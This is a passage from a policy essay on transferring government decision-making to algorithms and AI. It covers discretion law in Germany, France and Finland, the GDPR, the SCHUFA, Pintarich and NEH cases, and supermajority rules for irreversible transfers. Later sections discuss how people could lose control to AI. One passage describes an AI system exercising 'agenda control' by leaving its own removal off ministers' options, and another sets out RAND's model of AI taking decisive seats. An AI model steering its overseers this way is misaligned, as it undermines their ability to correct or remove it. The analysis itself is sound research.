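### Why discretion matters

An official has discretion when the law allows more than one decision. If a statute grants €200 a month to every parent of a child under six, parliament has made the choice and the benefits office only checks the child's age, so automating the payment transfers very little power. But if a statute provides that the office "may" waive repayment of money it paid by mistake, parliament has left the choice to the official handling the case. Automating the waiver transfers that choice to the program or the people who designed it.

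Courts had a related rule long before computers. An official who has discretion must use it, so a court can overturn a refusal if the official applied a fixed policy without considering whether the case was exceptional. A program that applies the same criteria to everyone has the same flaw, because it is designed without a way to consider exceptions.

The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* describes how Arkansas hired a company in 2016 to automate the assessment of disabled patients' needs. The program reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems", a mistake that a nurse who had met the patient would have been very unlikely to make.

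### Germany's two conditions

Since 2017, Section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a decision entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment" (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). A margin of assessment is leeway in judging whether a legal condition is met, such as whether an exam answer deserves a pass.

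The permission to automate can be narrow. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets regional broadcasters fully automate their licence-fee notices, but again excludes decisions that involve discretion. A ministerial regulation also counts as a legal provision, so the permission need not come from parliament.

The separate codes for taxes and social benefits allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to look at the case. A taxpayer can create such a reason by writing in a special field on the tax return. The rule on benefits does not mention discretion.

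Section 35a is arguably too strict. Agencies already narrow their officials' discretion with internal guidelines, and a program could apply those guidelines to routine cases and leave the unusual ones to people. This would work for many parking permits. However, somebody has to recognise the unusual cases. The German tax form leaves this partly to the citizen, but to do the same, the Arkansas patient would have had to guess that the program checked for foot problems.

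### France and Finland require rules written in advance

In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let public authorities make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The senators who challenged it argued that the administration would give up its power to assess each person's situation. They also feared that self-learning programs would apply rules nobody had adopted. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Council upheld the law because the algorithm could only apply rules and criteria that the authority had defined beforehand.

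French law therefore lets an authority use its discretion in advance, by choosing the criteria, and then leave the individual cases to a program. Section 35a, by contrast, does not allow full automation where the authority has discretion.

The Council relied on several safeguards:

- The authority must tell people that an algorithm produced the decision and explain its main features on request. If a protected secret prevents this, the authority may not rely on the algorithm alone.
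- People must be able to appeal within the administration, and whoever handles the appeal may not rely on the algorithm alone either.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, including data about health or ethnic origin.

The authority must also control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled a particular person's case. The Council therefore concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules cannot be the sole basis of a decision unless the authority checks and approves the revisions. So a ministry whose supplier replaced the model every four months would have to check and approve each new version.

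Most language models do not change between updates, so the ban on unsupervised revision would not exclude them. The duty to explain is a bigger obstacle. According to a note to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, the duty would prevent automatic decisions by algorithms that the administration can no longer control or explain. The note gave deep learning, which today's language models use, as an example.

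Finland's 2023 amendments to its Administrative Procedure Act combine elements of the German and French approaches. An authority may automate a matter only if it needs no case-by-case judgement, or if an official has already made that judgement. The program must follow processing rules that people have written in advance, a requirement the government understood to exclude machine learning. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision must normally be able to ask for a free review by a person. Finland's constitution makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of their actions. In 2019, a deputy ombudsman criticised the tax authority because it was unclear which official was answerable for its automated decisions.

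### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies in all three countries. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards. Governments mostly need the last exception. Article 22 does not distinguish between discretion and the application of rules, so it also covers routine tax assessments.

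The word "solely" might allow an organisation to avoid the article by having one person approve the result. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in the *SCHUFA* case (CJEU, 2023). SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A woman whose loan application had failed asked how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and said that its customers made the decisions.

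The CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit score was an automated decision where it played "a determining role" in whether a bank granted credit. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused credit when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman would have had no one to turn to for an explanation of her score, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision and so would have had no duty to explain it, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

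A benefits agency that buys risk scores and nearly always follows them is in much the same position as the bank. Under *SCHUFA*, the supplier's score could need its own legal basis, even if an official signs every refusal. This approach is closer to the German chain of legitimation than to the Irish test, because it depends on what determines the outcome in practice. But the judges did not say how often a bank must follow a score before the score counts as determining the outcome. They also took the facts about the banks from the German court, and a claimant elsewhere may struggle to prove similar facts.

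### Can a letter be a decision if nobody decided?

The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows that requiring human thought can hurt the citizen. A tax officer entered information into a template, and a computer produced a letter saying that a lump sum of about A$839,000 would settle a taxpayer's debt, including interest. The taxpayer paid it, but the tax office then said it had never decided to waive the rest of the interest.

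The Federal Court of Australia agreed with the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that the officer had not made up their mind to waive anything. Kerr, dissenting, thought that the legal definition of a decision had to adapt to how agencies now make decisions.

The majority's test fits the view that discretion belongs to people, but it let the agency disown a letter it had sent because nobody at the agency had thought about it. An agency could use the same argument whenever keeping an automated promise would cost it money. Many Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as an official's decision. This protects the citizen but also permits the automation.

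### The grants that ChatGPT sorted

In April 2025 more than 1,400 scholars and institutions learned that the US National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, had cancelled their grants. Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had drawn up the final list of grants to cancel. Judge McMahon (2026) describes how they did it in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

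The president had ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated each grant's connection to DEI, and one of the DOGE staff then looked for more grants to cancel among those rated unconnected. He gave ChatGPT short descriptions of these grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no, with a reason, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and nobody at DOGE read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, and for a plan to digitise old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra.

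Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare some of the grants but conceded that "it's your decision", and DOGE refused. DOGE staff wrote the cancellation notices, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them.

McMahon ruled for the grantees in May 2026, holding that DOGE had no power to cancel the grants because Congress had given authority over them to the NEH's chair. McMahon called McDonald's signature "simply a fig leaf". The ruling also found that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, because DOGE had selected grants for their ideas and for traits such as race and religion. When the government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers, McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National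 Endowment for the Humanities* reports that the NEH has begun restoring the grants.

The ruling does not forbid officials to let a language model decide. McMahon did not reach the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids arbitrary decisions and would have been the natural way to challenge that method. Suppose McDonald had asked ChatGPT which grantees had missed a reporting deadline and cancelled every grant it named. That would have involved neither usurped authority nor discrimination, and whether it was lawful would depend on questions this case left open.

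Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, reads the ruling as treating language models as tools and argues that agencies should use them only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the output. This advice is sensible but goes further than the ruling. McMahon's approach has a clear advantage over the one in *Pintarich*, because a government that cannot treat its software as separate from itself has to answer for what the software produces. But holding the government responsible for a decision does not ensure that any official made it.

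### The official who signs everything

Most of these laws apply only when no person takes part, so the simplest way around them is to add a person. Suppose an official approves 300 automated refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which leaves 90 seconds for each file. Section 35a would probably not apply, because the decisions are no longer "fully" automatic.

European data protection authorities have long said that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result, and a French ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale refers to human intervention that is real and not merely formal. Finding out whether the intervention was real is harder, and most people who lose a benefit will never get as far as the plaintiffs in the NEH case did. There, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed that anyone had used AI. It produced about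 3,700 more after the judge ordered a fuller record, but it still could not identify a single grant that the DOGE staff member had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason for cancelling it.

From 2014, Poland used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups, and each person's group determined what help they could get. Job-centre staff could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in 0.58% of cases. That rate alone does not prove that staff deferred too readily to the program, but they had little time for each person, and some feared having to justify a change to their supervisors.

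Experiments can show more, because researchers know which advice is bad. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

Training may not solve this. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI diagnosed six written cases with access to a language model's advice. The half who received deliberately wrong advice on three of the cases scored about 73%, against 85% for those who received only correct advice. This was a small trial of medical diagnosis, but few benefit officers will have had that much training.

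Three experiments in the Netherlands, published by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in 2023, had less discouraging results. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. Each experiment had between 605 and 1,345 participants, and the largest used civil servants. Excessive deference may therefore be a problem with advice in general, and a law aimed only at machines would miss part of it.

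Disagreeing with the algorithm more often would not necessarily improve decisions either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on bail, the conditions for releasing a defendant before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better.

This would be a good argument for removing the official if accuracy were the only aim, but it works best where there is a right answer, such as a diagnosis or whether a defendant returns to court. Whether to waive a debt for a family in difficulty often has no right answer, and the law gives the choice to an official because voters can hold that official's minister to account. An official who adds nothing to accuracy can therefore still be necessary, but only if the official actually makes the choice. The experiments suggest that many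 people in that position would not notice when they ought to choose differently.

### Some countries are loosening the rules

Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2018, lets one official, several officials together or an automated process make a decision. Unlike German law, it does not exclude discretionary decisions from automation, though Swedish authorities must still follow the GDPR and any special rules in their field. Sweden extended automated decision-making to municipalities in 2022.

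The United Kingdom kept Article 22 in its own law when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now fully automate significant decisions without meeting one of the old exceptions, as long as people can learn about the decision, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, which would include most disability claims. The main protection now comes after the decision instead of before it, which helps people who have the time and knowledge to complain.

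The Act does improve on the old text in one way, by treating a decision as solely automated unless there is "meaningful human involvement", so a signature alone should not be enough. But a minister can, with the approval of both Houses, make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful.

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025. Its version would have listed the cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and would have let companies treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop this change. The states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and must now settle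 a final text with the European Parliament. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes proposed by members of the Parliament, so Article 22 could still change. Even the Commission's version would have affected governments less than companies, because it kept the exception for decisions authorised by law.

### Can an ordinary law limit a transfer?

A legislature can change most of these rules in the same way that it made them.

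| Rule | Main requirement | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | A legal provision that permits automation, and no discretion | Parliament, by ordinary law |
| France, 2018 law | Criteria set in advance, an explanation and an appeal to a person | Parliament, by ordinary law, subject to the Constitutional Council |
| Finland, 2023 amendments | Rules written in advance, and no need for case-by-case judgement | Parliament, by ordinary law, subject to its constitutional committee |
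| EU, Article 22 | Human involvement, or one of three exceptions | The European Parliament and a qualified majority of member states |
| UK, 2025 Act | Information and human review, with stricter limits for sensitive data | Parliament, by ordinary law |

Even an ordinary law binds ministers and agencies until they get it changed. In the NEH case, an ordinary statute from 1965 was enough to defeat DOGE's claim to power over the grants.

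But an ordinary law does not restrain a majority that wants the transfer. The majority may not have to repeal the law, because it can pass a separate law for each field, as Germany did for taxes and social benefits. Each law may be reasonable, but nobody has to consider their combined effect, just as the Norwegian parliament does not have to do so for small transfers to European agencies.

France and Finland offer somewhat more protection because their rules have constitutional support. The French Council upheld automated decisions after finding the safeguards adequate, so it would probably strike down a later law that dropped all of them. But the Council did not hold that the constitution requires each safeguard, so a government could try removing them one at a time.

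In EU member states, the strongest protection against fully automated decisions comes from EU law, made under powers those states have already transferred. Because EU law has primacy, no national parliament can repeal or override Article 22 of the GDPR. The article lets each parliament authorise automated decisions by ordinary law, but only with suitable safeguards. The British Parliament has been free to remove those safeguards since the UK left the EU.

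## Irreversible transfers and the case for more than a simple majority

When a parliament removes a safeguard by ordinary law, the next parliament can restore it in the same way. This is one reason democracies can let simple majorities decide so much. But this remedy doesn't work if a transfer of public authority can no longer be undone by the time the majority changes its mind.

### Legal and practical revocability

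A transfer is legally revocable if the law allows the state to take the power back. It is practically revocable if the state could do so in a reasonable time and without abandoning the work. The Lisbon judgment's requirement that transfers be revocable "in principle" concerns only legal revocability.

A transfer that is legally revocable may still be hard to reverse in practice, and the opposite can also be true. A ministry may have the right to cancel its benefits software on 30 days' notice but have no staff left who can decide the claims. Another ministry may have promised to use a supplier's software for ten years but still be able to return to its old procedures next month if it pays damages.

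*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes people's current influence from their risk of losing it permanently. An army that lets AI choose its targets during a one-month emergency has little influence over those choices, but it may be well placed to take them back. A tax office that checks every AI decision has a lot of influence now, but if it has stopped training new inspectors, it may be poorly placed to keep it. Practical revocability concerns the risk of permanent loss, so counting the decisions people still make is not enough to measure it.

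### What it took to leave the EU

Britain's departure from the EU is the best-known test of whether a state can take back transferred powers. Article 50 made the departure lawful, and the departing state and the other members can extend its two-year limit if they all agree.

British voters chose to leave the European Union on 23 June 2016. The government gave notice in March 2017, obtained three extensions and took the country out on 31 January 2020. Most EU rules continued to apply until the end of 2020, four and a half years after the vote.

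Much of the delay was political, because the House of Commons rejected the withdrawal agreement three times. But the state also lacked people with the right skills. The EU had negotiated Britain's trade agreements for more than 40 years, and the new trade department recruited a former New Zealand negotiator as its chief adviser on trade talks. The National Audit Office found that by the end of January 2020 government departments had spent at least £4.4 billion preparing to leave. More than 22,000 officials were working on the preparations at their peak in October 2019.

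Britain made the task easier by copying most EU law into its own law, so that it could take the power back first and decide how to use it later. In May 2023 the government abandoned a plan to let most of the remaining EU law expire at the end of that year. Northern Ireland still applies many EU rules on goods.

So after 47 years of membership, Britain could still reverse the transfer in practice, but only with great difficulty. Britain had advantages that a state taking authority back from AI might lack. It could hire from countries that still negotiated their own trade agreements, and it could copy the EU's rules because they were written down. A ministry that wanted to keep an AI system's way of deciding while training new staff would need to keep the model, which the supplier might not allow.

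### How the Pentagon stopped using Claude

A test involving AI began on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered the US government to stop using products from the AI company Anthropic and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, as Ma reported in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude was the first that the Pentagon had brought into its classified networks. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being allowed to use it for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

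Before the order, an official conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)). The Pentagon's chief AI officer then expected to need more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products used in military operations in Iran (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

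Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some staff delayed giving up Claude because they were still using it to automate tasks, while others went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Palantir, a defence contractor, would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. The head of another contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

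The move was faster than that. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved, including all of Maven. He added that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT, and said relying on a single model had been a mistake (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), more than a month after the deadline (Qué!, *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic*, 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

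It therefore took the Pentagon about seven months to remove an AI system from work that included weapons targeting. This suggests a supplier's power to forbid certain uses may not last long when its competitors sell something similar. But the Pentagon mostly moved the work to other companies' models, and there is little sign that it gave any back to people apart from some of the data searches. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* notes that replacing one model with another takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. The case is little evidence of whether the Pentagon could now manage without AI.

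### What would make a transfer to AI hard to undo

People keep a skill by using it. If an AI system decides every disability claim, experienced caseworkers will eventually retire, and new staff will have no claims to learn on. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models this loss of skill using figures from education, medicine, navigation and aviation, and finds a threshold beyond which it becomes hard to reverse.

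Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model the knowledge that a community shares. In their model, people who get good answers from AI have less reason to learn things themselves, but the community's knowledge depends on their learning. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI agents do more harm than good. These results are theoretical, and government offices may behave differently. If the results do hold for government, an AI system's good performance is no evidence that the state could manage without it, and may even be a warning sign that it could not.

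Rebuilding expertise also costs money that a ministry could spend on the AI system already doing the job. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) therefore proposes constitutionally protected budgets for long-term planning and prevention, which only a supermajority could change. The concern about money is plausible, but Sahoo's estimates of how many decades a state has before the loss becomes irreversible come from a simulation, not from observing real institutions.

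The Pentagon could change suppliers because several companies sold comparable models. A tax authority would find it harder to switch if its supplier stored the tax records in a format that no other system could read, or if all the supplier's competitors had gone out of business.

An AI system's speed can also make a transfer of authority hard to reverse. Suppose a system decides 10,000 benefit claims a day, and a person needs half an hour for each. Replacing it would take about 670 full-time caseworkers, which is expensive but possible. But however many people a government hired, they could not respond in time to a cyberattack that unfolds in seconds, so withdrawing AI from that work would mean accepting a weaker defence.

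Finally, an AI system may influence the decision about whether to remove it. If a ministry asks its AI system to compare options for next year's budget, and none of them involves removing the system, the minister may never consider doing so. Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, an American research organisation, calls this "agenda control" in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). The system could omit the option without any wish to survive, simply because earlier budgets had never included it.

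### RAND's model of how people lose control

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, try to measure the loss of control before it becomes permanent. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing, and minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. The model tracks the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and the number of people in them.

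Suppose a board of five grants licences by majority vote, so any three members can settle a case. If AI systems take two of the seats, the three people can still decide anything they agree on, including whether to remove the AI systems. If AI systems take a third seat, a decision still takes three votes, but the two remaining people need at least one of them to come from an AI system. If all three systems run the same model and always vote alike, they are in effect a single member that decides every case.

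This is the end state that Moon and Boudreaux identify, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. People can reach it by losing their seats to automation or by sharing them with AI systems that vote. They can also lose power while keeping every seat if AI controls the agenda, because they then choose only among options that AI has selected.

The end state does not by itself prove that the loss is permanent. A human dictator is also a single coalition that decides everything, and people have overthrown dictators. Boudreaux gives separate reasons to expect it to be permanent: the AI systems would have to agree to give the power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. How much these reasons matter depends on facts outside the model.

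The model's practical use is to draw attention to trends. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the system handles. RAND also recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. A ministry could test this each year by having staff decide a week's claims without the system.

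### The argument for a supermajority

People who lose a vote have good reason to accept the result if they might win the next one. If a government raises taxes, its opponents may win the next election and lower them. But if a majority hands over a power permanently, the losers cannot win it back later, and neither can people who were too young to vote. Requiring a supermajority makes it less likely that a narrow, temporary majority will make such a transfer, although any transfer that passes is still permanent.

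The cost of mistakes supports the same conclusion. Suppose an AI system for the tax office would save €100 million a year for 40 years if it works and lose €100 million a year if it fails. Parliament can adopt it now or wait one four-year term, by which time another country's experience will have shown whether it works.

If the system works, adopting it now instead of waiting gains four years of savings, or €400 million. If it fails and the next parliament can remove it, the mistake costs €400 million. Parliament should therefore go ahead if success is more likely than failure. But if nobody can remove the system, failure costs €4 billion over the 40 years. That is ten times the possible gain, so parliament should adopt the system now only if it is at least 91% sure of success.

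That percentage is a level of confidence, not a share of the vote. In *Brexit*, Moldovanu and Rosar (2021) model voters who repeatedly choose between remaining in a union, which lets them vote again later, and leaving, which is final. The share of voters who would gain from leaving in the short term changes with events such as a recession or a refugee crisis. If both choices were reversible, a simple majority would be the best rule. Because leaving is final, remaining has an "option value", and the best threshold for leaving is one half plus that value.

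The threshold depends on how much voters care about the future. Suppose the share of voters who would gain is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100%. If voters give the next period a weight of *d* compared with this one, Moldovanu and Rosar's equation gives a threshold of (1 − √(1 − *d*)) / *d*. A weight of 0.75 produces a threshold of two-thirds, and a weight of 0.96 produces five-sixths. If each period is a four-year term, these weights mean discounting the future by about 7% and 1% a year. Germany uses two-thirds and Denmark uses five-sixths, but the match is a coincidence, and different assumptions would give other thresholds.

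In the model, a simple majority can also make a choice that its own members would regret. Suppose everyone would be better off in the long run if the country never left. A voter who expects the others to vote to leave soon anyway has little reason to keep voting to stay, so they vote on their current grievance. If enough voters think this way, the country leaves. A sufficiently high threshold prevents this, because voters no longer expect to leave so soon. A widespread belief that AI will inevitably run the government could have a similar effect on legislators.

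### Objections to supermajorities

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, when a group chooses between two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions: it always gives a result (which may be a tie), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one vote break a tie. A two-thirds requirement does not treat the options alike, because it takes two supporters of a change to outweigh one opponent.

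The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that a rule should always treat both options alike. If one option allows another vote and the other rules it out, that is a reason to treat them differently. This reply justifies a higher threshold only for transfers that are hard to undo, and many uses of AI in government are not.

The political scientist Anthony McGann argues in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority* (2004) that majority rule protects minorities better than supermajority rules do. Under majority rule, a group that loses can win over part of the majority and overturn the decision. A supermajority rule gives a veto only to minorities that like things as they are. For example, if caseworkers routinely refuse valid claims from people with mental illness, a two-thirds rule would help people who are content with the caseworkers block a fairer AI system. This is a real drawback of supermajority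 rules, but McGann's argument depends on being able to overturn decisions later, so it gives little support to letting a bare majority make an irreversible one.

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects in *Counting the Many* (2014) that supermajority rules fail to give citizens' judgements equal weight and tend to protect the already powerful. Schwartzberg would slow constitutional change by other means, such as requiring time for deliberation and more than one majority vote. Sweden already has a similar option for transfers of power to the EU, which can pass by two ordinary votes with an election in between. This may suit transfers to AI better than a supermajority rule, because voters get a say and there is time to see how the system performs. But it offers little protection if the same majority wins the election.

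A supermajority rule can also make people less cautious. Messner and Polborn (2012) find that a supermajority is the best rule for an irreversible project, but that people may approve a project under it that they would have postponed under a simple majority. One possible reason is that the project's supporters fear they will not reach the threshold again. A threshold can also be too high. *On the Optimal Majority Rule* finds that unanimity causes excessive delay. Under the assumptions that gave a threshold of five-sixths in Moldovanu and Rosar's model, requiring unanimity would be worse than a simple majority.

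Refusing an AI system can also do permanent harm. If a system for directing ambulances would save 50 lives a year, a four-year delay would mean 200 deaths that no later vote could reverse. Since both approval and refusal can have permanent consequences, the argument for supermajorities has to be that a refusal leaves the next parliament free to choose differently, while an irreversible transfer does not. Even this has exceptions, since a country that refused to use AI in its defences could lose a war and, with it, the freedom to make its own decisions.

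Moldovanu and Rosar consider a rule that would help with unnecessary delay. Either side must win by a set margin to settle the question, and otherwise there is another vote in the next period. Before the Brexit referendum, Nigel Farage, a leading campaigner for leaving, said that a 52–48 vote to remain would be "unfinished business". Under a rule that required 60%, the actual result of 52–48 for leaving would have been unfinished business too. For AI, this would mean that a proposal with 55% support would come back for another vote instead of failing for good. (Whether voters can judge such proposals is a separate question.)

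### A high threshold to hand over and a low one to take back

The argument from irreversibility applies only to handing a power over, so a constitution could require a supermajority to transfer a power to AI but only a simple majority to end the transfer. In a parliament of 100, a two-thirds rule would require 67 votes to hand over a power. If the other 33 members voted against, ending the transfer by a simple majority would require 18 of its supporters to change sides or lose their seats to opponents of the transfer. If ending it also required two-thirds, 34 would have to do so. Requiring two-thirds in both directions would protect the transfer as strongly as it had protected the old arrangement.

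The drawback of this asymmetric rule is that if 51 members can end a transfer at any time, a ministry may hesitate to spend years reorganising its work around an AI system, and a supplier may charge more to cover the risk. That drawback is reasonable to accept for powers as important as deciding who goes to prison, but probably not for scheduling road repairs.

Taking a power back can also be harder to reverse than transferring it. Leaving the EU meant taking powers back, but Moldovanu and Rosar treat it as the irreversible option because Britain might have to wait a generation to rejoin. Every member state would have to agree. By their reasoning, the higher threshold should have applied to leaving. With AI, taking the power back will usually be the more reversible step. While the Pentagon was phasing out Claude, officials considered doing so in a way that would allow a quick return. But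 a ministry that deleted its only copy of a model after the supplier had closed might never get it back.

A transfer can be legally revocable but hard to reverse in practice. Parliament may keep the right to end a transfer long after the last experienced caseworker has retired. A vote of 51 members could then switch the system off, but nobody would be left to decide the claims. The asymmetric rule therefore doesn't undermine itself by letting 51 members end a transfer that needs more than 51 votes to approve.

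## Can referendums and supermajorities decide technical questions?

A supermajority rule sets how many people must agree to a transfer, but it does not settle who should vote or ensure that they understand the question. Voters have already had to answer difficult questions about transfers, such as which court should hear patent disputes. Deciding whether an AI system should rule on benefit claims would be at least as difficult.

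### Do representatives hold power on trust?

The main argument for asking voters is that elected representatives are only their agents. The political scientist Vernon Bogdanor wrote in 1981 that voters entrust members of parliament with the power to make laws, "but they give them no authority to transfer this power". On this view, only a referendum can supply that authority. The idea goes back at least to John Locke, who wrote in 1689 that a legislature cannot hand law-making to others because the people have only delegated that power to it. Walsh reasoned similarly in *Crotty*.

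Constitutional theorists often call questions about who holds public power "constitutive" and say that only the people can answer them. In *Referendums as Representative Democracy*, Trueblood (2024) rejects this argument, denying that such a class of questions exists because constitutions do not divide authority clearly enough to separate them from the rest. Even if they did, a referendum could not take the decision away from representatives, who act on the result. Trueblood therefore sees a referendum as a way for voters to direct their representatives. There is good reason to hold one when, for example, the decision will be hard to change, divides the country, or has come up between elections.

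This is a fair description of how referendums work. Voters almost never draft the treaty they vote on, and after a No vote the government decides what to do next. But it does not fully answer Bogdanor, because a client still has to sign a contract even if a solicitor drafts it and carries it out.

Trueblood's objection works better against the idea that every transfer needs a vote. If representatives can never transfer power without permission, a council that lets software issue parking fines may need a referendum. A test based on how hard a decision will be to change avoids that result. The test also suits AI, because a software contract rarely looks like a constitutional question when a ministry signs it but may become one after ten years.

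Unlike Trueblood's reasons, however, the trust argument explains why the people are entitled to decide what happens to the power even if parliament would decide more wisely. If the power belongs to them, they have a right to choose, although the argument doesn't show that they will choose well.

### Should a referendum need more than half the votes?

Qvortrup and Trueblood (2023), in *The case for supermajority requirements in referendums*, argue that a bare majority is not enough when a binding referendum changes the constitution. They think requiring a minimum turnout is always defensible. Depending on the country, they would also require, for example, 60% of the vote or a separate majority in each region or community.

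Qvortrup and Trueblood respond to the objection that a threshold weighs votes unequally. They argue that the losers of a constitutional referendum get no early second chance and cannot bargain in parliament in the meantime, so a larger majority has to give them a reason to accept the result. Experiments in several European countries offer some support for this. Egger and Magni-Berton (2026), in *The Global State of Direct Democracy Report 2026*, describe how people's view of a referendum's legitimacy in these experiments depended strongly on the margin and the turnout.

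The minimum turnout requirement is the weakest part of the proposal. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, recommends against such requirements in its code of good practice on referendums because they treat people who stay at home like people who vote No. Suppose 100 people can vote, at least 50 must take part, 30 support a transfer and 25 oppose it. If everyone with an opinion votes, the transfer passes by 30 to 25. The opponents can block it only by staying at home, which would reduce turnout to 30.

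Qvortrup and Trueblood answer that a proposal that fails for lack of turnout has a different political meaning from one that voters reject. That may be true, but the legal effect is the same, and a No campaign that notices this will tell its supporters to stay at home. A better rule would require Yes votes from a set share of the electorate, because then an extra No vote could never help the proposal.

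The Venice Commission advises against that rule too, since a proposal could win a majority of votes and still fail, which might cause a political crisis. In British Columbia in 2005, about 57% of voters supported a new electoral system, but the law required 60%, so the province kept its old one. Qvortrup and Trueblood reasonably call such situations manageable. They think arguing after the vote about what counts as a majority is much more dangerous. Canadians might have that argument if Quebec voted to secede, because Canada's Clarity Act does not set a number in advance.

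Their argument about minorities supports a narrower conclusion. They imagine a country where 51% speak one language and vote to abolish the rights of the 49% who speak another. A 60% threshold would prevent this, but not if the larger group made up 65% of the country. Only requiring a separate majority in each group would reliably protect the smaller one. The people most affected by a transfer of authority to AI may also be a small share of the electorate. If 5% of voters claim a disability benefit, the other 95% could hand decisions about those claims to a machine under any national threshold in use.

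Thresholds can also work against minorities, as McGann argues. Egger and Magni-Berton report that Anna Krämling examined more than 500 referendums and found that ethnic and sexual minorities benefited from them, especially when the votes were binding and required neither a minimum turnout nor a supermajority.

Another difficulty, raised by Schwartzberg's critique of supermajority rules, is that the reasons for a supermajority may favour a threshold above 50% but do not explain why a country should choose 60% over two-thirds. Qvortrup and Trueblood accept this and say that the right number depends on what would give each group equal standing in the country concerned, but this does not produce a number either. A voting age of 18 is also somewhat arbitrary, yet the law needs a voting age. An arbitrary threshold is a serious problem mainly if somebody chooses it after seeing the polls.

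Voters may not want a higher threshold. In August 2023, Ohio voters rejected a proposal to raise the vote required to amend the state's constitution from a simple majority to 60%.

### What a vote can tell us about the right answer

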